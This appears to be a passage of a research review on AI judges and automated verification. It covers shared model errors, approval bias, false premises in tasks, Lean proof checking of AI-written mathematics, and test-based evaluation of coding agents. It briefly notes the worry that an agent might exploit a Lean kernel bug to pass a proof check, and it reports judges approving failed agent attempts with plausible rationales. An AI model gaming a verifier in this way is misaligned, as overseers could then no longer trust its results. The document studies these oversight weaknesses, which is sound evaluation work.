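Agreement among AI judges can also mislead, because they may agree with each other more than with people. *NormasTCU* (2026) had four people and three models rate how relevant Brazilian documents were to search queries, using two prompts for each model. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between people and 0.63 to 0.91 between the models' sets of ratings, but 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and a person. Even the highest agreement between a model and a person was below the lowest between two people. The models tended to rate documents as more relevant than the people did, and those with the smallest upward bias agreed with people best.

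## Why do AI judges miss errors that a domain expert would catch?

An AI judge can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to identify the right answer, or because it makes the same mistake as the generator. It can also accept a false statement in the task description, be biased towards approval, or give more weight to an answer's style than to its substance. Researchers have studied each cause separately, and the remedies differ. For example, adding more judges does not help if they all lack the relevant knowledge.

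### Judging without knowing the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on questions the judges could not answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Three people then marked each answer right or wrong, with the same financial professionals marking answers to the finance questions. An answer with any wrong part was marked wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

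One question concerns telephones leased for two years from April 2023, with $3,000 due at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. International accounting rules let a company spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December 2023 is $7,875. A judge without knowledge of this rule might accept an answer of $3,000, the amount paid in those nine months.

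Five of the models then acted as judges. They saw one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human-written reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: judge's own reference | Could not answer: human-written reference |
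|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer. A human-written reference brought GPT-4o's kappa back up to 0.83, so little of the drop came from these questions being harder to grade in general, though they probably are. Letting the judge write its own reference did not help, because it then compared both answers with a wrong reference.

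The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with a human-written one. It was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed, and fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. An expert can save time by checking a model's reference instead of writing one, but skipping the check is risky. MT-Bench gives judges references written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

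These judges are now old, and current models could answer more of the questions without help. A developer would still have to find out which questions a judge needs help with.

### Errors that models share

A judge may also have learned something false. If the generator learned the same thing, the judge will accept the mistake, and the developer won't see a disagreement that would reveal it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.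 So did accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. As models improve, such cases would make up a growing share of the remaining "errors". The study does not separate these cases from real mistakes.

The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because the judge gave no credit for right answers that differed from its own.

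*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar effect when judges marked free-text answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers therefore doesn't make an evaluation neutral.

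A common remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much this can help. Suppose two models check the same claims, f₁ and f₂ are their false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

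If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the rate to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's false acceptance rate reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

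The experiments fit this calculation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of various sizes, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

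They also tried to detect shared errors without an answer key by asking models to judge contradictory statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. But the check misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 11% were.

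### Why larger panels add so little

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

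k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would happen less than once if their errors were independent. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli gave these methods the correct answers. This agrees with the earlier result that a third of wrong mathematics answers passed at least six of eight judges.

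In this experiment, a judge made an "error" when it disagreed with most ordinary readers, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. Some of the errors the judges shared may therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences the same way. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where the judges compared pairs of answers.

Ambiguity matters more when the criteria are subjective. For *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three people and five AI judges score 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two AI judges, of two people, and of an AI judge and a person.

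| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (meets requirements that can be verified) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high, respectively. Averaging the judges' scores would emphasize the judgments they share, which differ from those people share. On task quality, where there was something definite to check, most of this gap disappeared. Judges and people differed on examples involving access to healthcare, affordability, unnecessary medical treatment and emotional framing.

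Mukherjee and colleagues then trained three judges on human ratings of health advice in three of the languages. Before training, the judges used a much narrower range of scores than people did. Afterwards their range was about the same as people's, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The best result, 0.18, came from one trained judge that also saw examples with human ratings.

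*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that five leading models agreed more with one another than with three other models. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than a single eight-billion-parameter judge trained on people's choices. When a panel of AI judges shares a standard that differs from people's, collecting human verdicts may help a developer more than adding judges.

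### A false premise in the task

The judge usually works from the same task description as the generator, so a mistake in the description can mislead both. For example, Costco's fiscal year ends around the end of August. If a user requested a spreadsheet and wrongly said the fiscal year ends in December, the generator could label it that way and the judge could pass it, but an analyst who follows the company would notice the error.

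In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by adding one false sentence to programming tasks. They did not change what the program had to do or the hidden tests that determined whether it was correct. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a verifier wrote its own tests from the same description. The system then used the results of those tests to choose a program.

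With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on one benchmark, the false sentence lowered the share of tasks with at least one correct program from 91% to 84%. The share for which the system chose a correct program fell further, from 86% to 72%. The share for which the system had a correct program but submitted a wrong one rose from 5% to 12%.

In one task, the false sentence was about the order of the numbers in a list. The chosen program found the first even number and treated every number after it as even. A list such as 2, 3, 4 would have exposed the mistake, but the verifier's tests contained no such list. A correct program was among the 64, but it scored lower on the verifier's tests.

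Across the tasks, the false sentence made the verifier write fewer tests that could contradict it. The share of such tests fell more for larger models, by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 12.9 for the 14-billion and 18.9 for the 32-billion. A true but irrelevant sentence made little difference. When the researchers removed the false sentence only from the verifier's instructions, the system passed over a correct program less often.

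The table compares several remedies for the seven-billion-parameter model by how often the system chose a correct program when the task contained a false sentence.

| Method | Correct program chosen |
|---|---|
| Original verifier | 77.0% |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.0% |
| More programs to choose from | 76.7% |
| Separate auditor that does not rely on the premise | 81.8% |
| The same auditor with more computation | 82.4% |

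Adding more tests barely helped because the same false sentence influenced them too. With the auditor, the system did about as well as it had without the false sentence (82.1%). The gain was only about eight tasks in 148, and all the models in the study are small or old. He and colleagues also built a predictor that used patterns in the verifier's test results to find tasks where the system had passed over a correct program. It scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A developer could use something like it to decide which outputs a person should review.

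An auditor of code can try many kinds of input, including ones the description doesn't mention, but this wouldn't reveal when Costco's fiscal year ends. To catch a mistake in that date, the judge needs a reason to doubt it and a source outside the request, such as the company's annual report.

### A leaning towards approval

Judges of agents' work approve too much of it even when the task description is accurate. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that read images as well as text. The judges used screenshots and a record of each action to decide whether the agent had succeeded in each of about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers. The correct verdicts came from scripts with access to the computer's final state, after the researchers had fixed some faulty scripts.

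In one kind of task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product with a particular feature. It searched for the product, put the first result in the basket and stopped. The judge approved, although the agent had neither sorted the results by price nor paid. In another case, the judge accepted an answer that was not supported by anything the agent had seen. The judges often wrote plausible reasons for these verdicts.

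The weakest judge in Andrade and colleagues' results caught only 34% of failures, although they summarise the problem as failure detection "as low as 50%". Rewording the judges' instructions did not solve the problem. Averaged over 28 prompt templates, one judge called about 70% of attempts successful when only 57% were. Majority voting did not help either, because a single verdict on a failed attempt at a web task was right only 48% of the time.

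The judges did not see the text the agent had written, so they cannot have been imitating its reasoning. The problem also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so self-preference does not fully explain it. It was worse when the agent was strong and the judge was weak.

To fix this, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful attempt would involve. Only then does it see the full record, which it evaluates against that description.

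| Judge | Failures caught: one step | Failures caught: two steps | Successes accepted: one step | Successes accepted: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

For GPT-5, the false acceptance rate drops from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of true acceptances. If half of an agent's attempts succeed, the share of the judge's approvals that are correct rises from about 80% to 87%.

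The judges' own descriptions of success worked better than criteria written for the benchmark. On the web tasks, a judge caught 47% of failures with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 53% with the benchmark's criteria and 71% with the two-step method. The judge could evidently describe what success required but did not use that information once it was shown the agent's attempt. A developer may therefore be able to correct much of this bias without an expert for everyday tasks such as shopping, but in a specialised field the judge's description of success could itself be wrong.

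The stricter judge also gave more useful feedback. An agent completed 45% of the web tasks alone, 46% with feedback from the ordinary judge and 54% with feedback from the two-step judge, though this last setup used about 2.2 times as much text as the agent alone. Some of the two-step judge's apparent mistakes were defensible. The scripts sometimes passed an agent that bought the first product it found if that product happened to be the cheapest, while the two-step judge rejected the purchase because the agent had never compared prices.

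### Style, order and self-preference

Features unrelated to correctness can also change a verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer, then saw the pair again with one irrelevant change. The researchers swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, gave it an emotional tone, added a fake citation, or claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. They also sent every original pair twice so they could subtract verdict changes that happen by chance.

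Early judges were known to be swayed by the order of the answers, but order hardly affects the 2026 judges in this comparison. Norman and colleagues found that order still affected some of their 21 judges, but they found very little length bias. Tone and fake citations still influence recent judges. All five 2026 judges also changed some verdicts when the researchers padded the better answer, which suggests that they now mark padding down, whereas older judges often rewarded length. The researchers told the judges to ignore length, but padding can make an answer less clear, so some of those changes may be reasonable.

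Cheaper judges could bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and gave more consistent verdicts, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A developer who switches to one of these models to save money needs to test it again for biases that the previous judge no longer had.

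This comparison did not cover self-preference, so it is less clear whether that bias has shrunk. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that read both images and text still tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written, and a human-written reference reduced it. Some apparent self-preference may therefore come from a lack of knowledge, since a judge that got a question wrong is likely to accept its own answer as correct.

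Developers can limit order effects by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Krumdick and colleagues did this and counted a tie when the two verdicts differed. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%. Swapping doesn't reduce the influence of tone, citations or padding, because these remain part of the answer in either position.

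### What a stronger model would and would not fix

Stronger models already show smaller order effects and, according to the JudgeBench results, are much better at recognising correct answers. They also tend to have less approval bias. The dietitian who objected to a ketogenic diet for a person with diabetes relied on published medical knowledge, which a current model may well have and apply.

These gains depend on how the judge compares with the generator, and generators improve too. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. Andrade and colleagues found that judges approved more failures when the agent was the stronger model. A company testing its best model may have no better model to use as the judge. Kohli cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of verified answers a developer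 needs.

Stronger models may not remove shared errors, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. False premises may also persist, since larger models in the programming experiment followed the false sentence more closely when they wrote tests. In both cases, the judge needs evidence that does not come from the same training or the same task description. This evidence can come from an expert, a measurement, an official document or a program that tests the output directly.

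Some verdicts depend on facts that no model could have learned, such as whether a patient can afford the recommended treatment or reach a clinic. The judge of the music studio was similarly limited because it could not hear the music. A judge can often use such facts if someone who knows them writes them down, just as GPT-4o could use a reference for questions it could not answer.

Criteria that people use but cannot fully state are harder to teach to an AI judge. The judges of health advice received human ratings in training and still ranked answers very differently from the human raters. Developers still need people who know the setting to make decisions of this kind, such as whether advice is realistic for a particular community.

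## Can tests and proof checkers replace the domain expert?

For at least some proofs, proof checkers have already replaced the expert who reads line by line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for months and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. By the next day, mathematicians had certified the proof as correct, although none of them could have read it in that time. The only thing they had to judge for themselves was whether the code proved the right theorem. In software and research, people have rarely written down exactly what a good result is, so automatic checks replace much less of the expert's work.

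### What Lean guarantees

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean proof must contain every step, including those an ordinary paper leaves to its readers, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The check is the same whether a mathematician wrote the proof or an AI system produced it on its thousandth attempt. The false acceptance rate is zero unless Lean itself has a bug.

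Such a verifier is most valuable when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves one in ten of the open problems it attempts. If an AI judge made errors at the average rates Iyengar measured on MATH-500, only about 17% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If the model wrote its proofs in Lean, every proof that Lean's kernel accepted would be correct. AI judges that read proofs in ordinary language, such as the one DeepSeek trained for its mathematics model, cannot guarantee this.

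The proof checker Lean does not guarantee that a theorem is the one mathematicians meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

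This mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone defines "prime" so that it accidentally includes every odd number. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes would still look like Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have studied since 1742. But it would have a one-line proof, since any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept that proof, and only someone who read the definition of "prime" would notice the problem.

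### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Buzzard's post, published eight days before Alpöge's proof, lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, used these questions to check the Riemann proof and published the results in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | How the communities answered it | What can settle it |
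|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement | Mathematicians |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | A machine |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A machine |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independent checkers accepted it | Machines, unless they share a bug |

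The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If it is true, every zero lies on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already had definitions of the function and the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised this theory, well before anyone had a proof. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, and nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's code.

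Compiling the code takes a powerful computer but no knowledge of number theory. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

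Code can compile without proving the intended theorem. A library this large could redefine a key term somewhere, so that a theorem with the right name has a different meaning. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared the statement in that file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the two statements were identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

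In Lean, an author can also declare an axiom, which is an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof. Someone could "prove" any theorem by making it an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. For the five main theorems in Alpöge's library, Sutherland found only the three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on.

The remaining danger is a bug in Lean. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a demonstration in which Lean displayed a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so successful compilation alone did not establish that the proof was correct.

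Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious bugs of this kind in Lean until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some users also worried that an agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several separately written checkers, on the theory that they are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematics does.

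Con-leche and a second checker with such a proof accepted Alpöge's theorem, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers in other programming languages. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. All these programs read an exported file that could not run code, so malicious instructions in the original library could not have interfered. Sutherland had Claude Code run the checks on a proof that Claude had helped write, but the result did not depend on Claude's honesty, because many other people repeated the compilation and got the same exported file.

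*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge as saying that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to read them. Machine checking replaced this reading entirely, but it did not show why the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians also want to know. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

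On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted Alessandro Masullo's proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. It was a 940-page draft in ordinary mathematical language, and one expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. AI judges can evidently help find faults in an ordinary proof quickly, but if they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to read the 940 pages before accepting the proof.

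### When the statement is long

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for Buzzard's question about the statement, because it can be stated in a few lines using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib does not have. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

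Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file containing the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

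Buzzard thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument works against definitions that leave something out, but a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. Only a reader who knows the groups can rule that out, and that reader would have to go through 5,600 lines of definitions, which is a lot of work but far less than reading the proof.

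### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that complete solutions were claimed for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service.

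OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs but didn't give a number in its announcement. The most commonly quoted figure, 42%, is a share of the manuscripts, though Leech and colleagues list it beside the 372 problems, which makes it look like a share of the results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, attributes to OpenAI a count of 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts, the number left after three withdrawals. The French site Actu Alt Plus gave a much lower count in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), with 162 of 722 manuscripts checked in Lean. But 162 would be 44% of the 372 problems, so the site may have counted problems and called them manuscripts.

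Even 42% may be too high if the figure is meant to cover each paper's main claim. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive, rather than the conjecture itself. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

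Even if all the Lean code compiled, someone would still need to check that each formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed these matches. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that people had still not systematically run the other tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Some statements are easy to check. For example, one paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

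The manuscripts without Lean code depend on human readers or other AI systems for checking. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In mid-November, Buzzard still counted only three retractions.

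The low rate of three withdrawals out of 722 is a poor estimate of how many errors remain, because it counts only errors that someone has found. The three withdrawals also amount to a single mistake, and they show how an error can spread when one new result relies on another. Other papers in the release have the same weakness. For example, the proof about whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which had been independently confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them.

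If one expert could check a manuscript in a week, the 419 without a formalised main result would take about eight years of uninterrupted work. Some are very long, and the paper on the zeta function, which does have Lean code, has 199 pages. More than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming" to describe the release to The Verge, according to Signal Desk. OpenAI has promised to add formalisations as it obtains them, which would let machines do some of the checking. It also plans to fund workshops to help mathematicians understand major results produced by AI.

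The two cases differ mainly because Alpöge's proof had complete code and a short statement that experts had already vetted, while many of OpenAI's manuscripts lacked one or the other. Which company's model is better has little to do with it. Mathematicians certified the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in a day, but five weeks after OpenAI's release they had not finished comparing its formal statements with the papers.

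### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, Lean has checked only the argument in the code, though readers may assume it has checked the argument in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result about the equations that govern fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can be correct even if the written argument is wrong.

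This matters to anyone who wants to use more than the paper's final result. A mathematician may want to borrow a lemma, adapt the method to another equation or teach it to students. For those purposes, somebody has to check the written proof as well. Alpöge's release had no written proof, so it avoided the problem.

Formalising mathematics faster would not necessarily make the results more useful. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. A single careful definition in Mathlib can support thousands of later theorems, and a faulty one in a hastily built library would affect every theorem that uses it.

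### Passing the tests and joining the project

Programmers can sometimes have the same certainty as mathematicians. Con-leche is an ordinary program with a proof that covers every possible input. This is feasible because its purpose, never to accept a false theorem, fits in one sentence. Few programs have a purpose that can be stated so exactly, so developers usually rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of. Tests can also repeat a mistake in the request, as they did when researchers added a false sentence to programming tasks.

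METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice examined whether code that passes tests is also good enough for a software project to accept. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to merge into the project. It estimated that the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. The agent often wrote too few tests of its own, documented its changes poorly, broke the project's formatting rules or produced code that would be hard to maintain.

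The second comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project merges. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so even experts in the same project often disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore measured the agents against this 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, for instance, the agent would score 50%.

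After this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests, which gives the tests a precision of about 50% if maintainers' decisions are the standard. Maintainers rejected changes that had poor code quality, broke other parts of the program, or failed to solve the intended problem. Tests that covered more of the program would catch some changes of the last two kinds, and automatic tools can enforce formatting rules. It is much harder to write a test for whether a design will make the program more difficult to change next year.

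These results show that a test-based benchmark score can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work a project could use as it stands. They don't show how often today's agents would eventually produce code that a project accepts. The tested agents dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025, and current ones are considerably better at programming. The tested agents also had no chance to revise their code in response to the maintainers' objections, as a human contributor normally would.

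### Research with no agreed test

In research, even the people who ask the question may be unable to write a test for a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering without help, and both projects would have passed a test of whether the software ran. But the original researchers, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work.

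An exact check moves the expert's work from judging answers to writing the specification, the precise description of what counts as correct. This saves the most work when the specification is short and many people can use it. Specialists vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib once, and anyone with a proof could then check it against that statement. The saving is smaller for the classification of finite simple groups, where someone still needs to read 5,600 lines of definitions. Software maintainers can turn some of their standards into tests, but they recognise other faults only when they see the code.

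## How do domain experts put their knowledge into a judge and check it?

Domain experts put their knowledge into an AI judge by writing its rubric, supplying reference answers and grading outputs for the judge to use as examples. They check the judge by grading more outputs themselves and comparing their grades with the judge's. Both jobs are slow, so developers have tried using models to write the rubrics and finding ways to get more use out of a few expert grades.

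### From a vague criterion to a tested judge

Suppose a clinic wants a judge for a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about patients' records. A physician might start with the criterion "gives accurate advice". This works only if the judge can already identify accurate advice, and two physicians could interpret it differently. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, requires each criterion to have a yes-or-no answer and use the actual values in the record, so "mentions the creatinine value" becomes "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL". (Creatinine is a waste product whose level in the blood indicates how well the kidneys work.) If a decision affects safety, one criterion must check that the answer does not make a dangerous recommendation. The clinic could require that the answer cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL, calls this normal for the patient,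 and does not advise a lower drug dose because of kidney function.

Many criteria in use are less definite. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leave the judge to decide how much certainty is too much and which cases are urgent.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* covers the remaining steps. Ideally, three experts mark 30 to 50 sample answers as pass or fail and write down their reasons. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.61, they go back to the answers they disagreed on and rewrite the rubric. The majority verdict on each answer becomes the standard, and the judge receives the same rubric with a few graded answers as examples.

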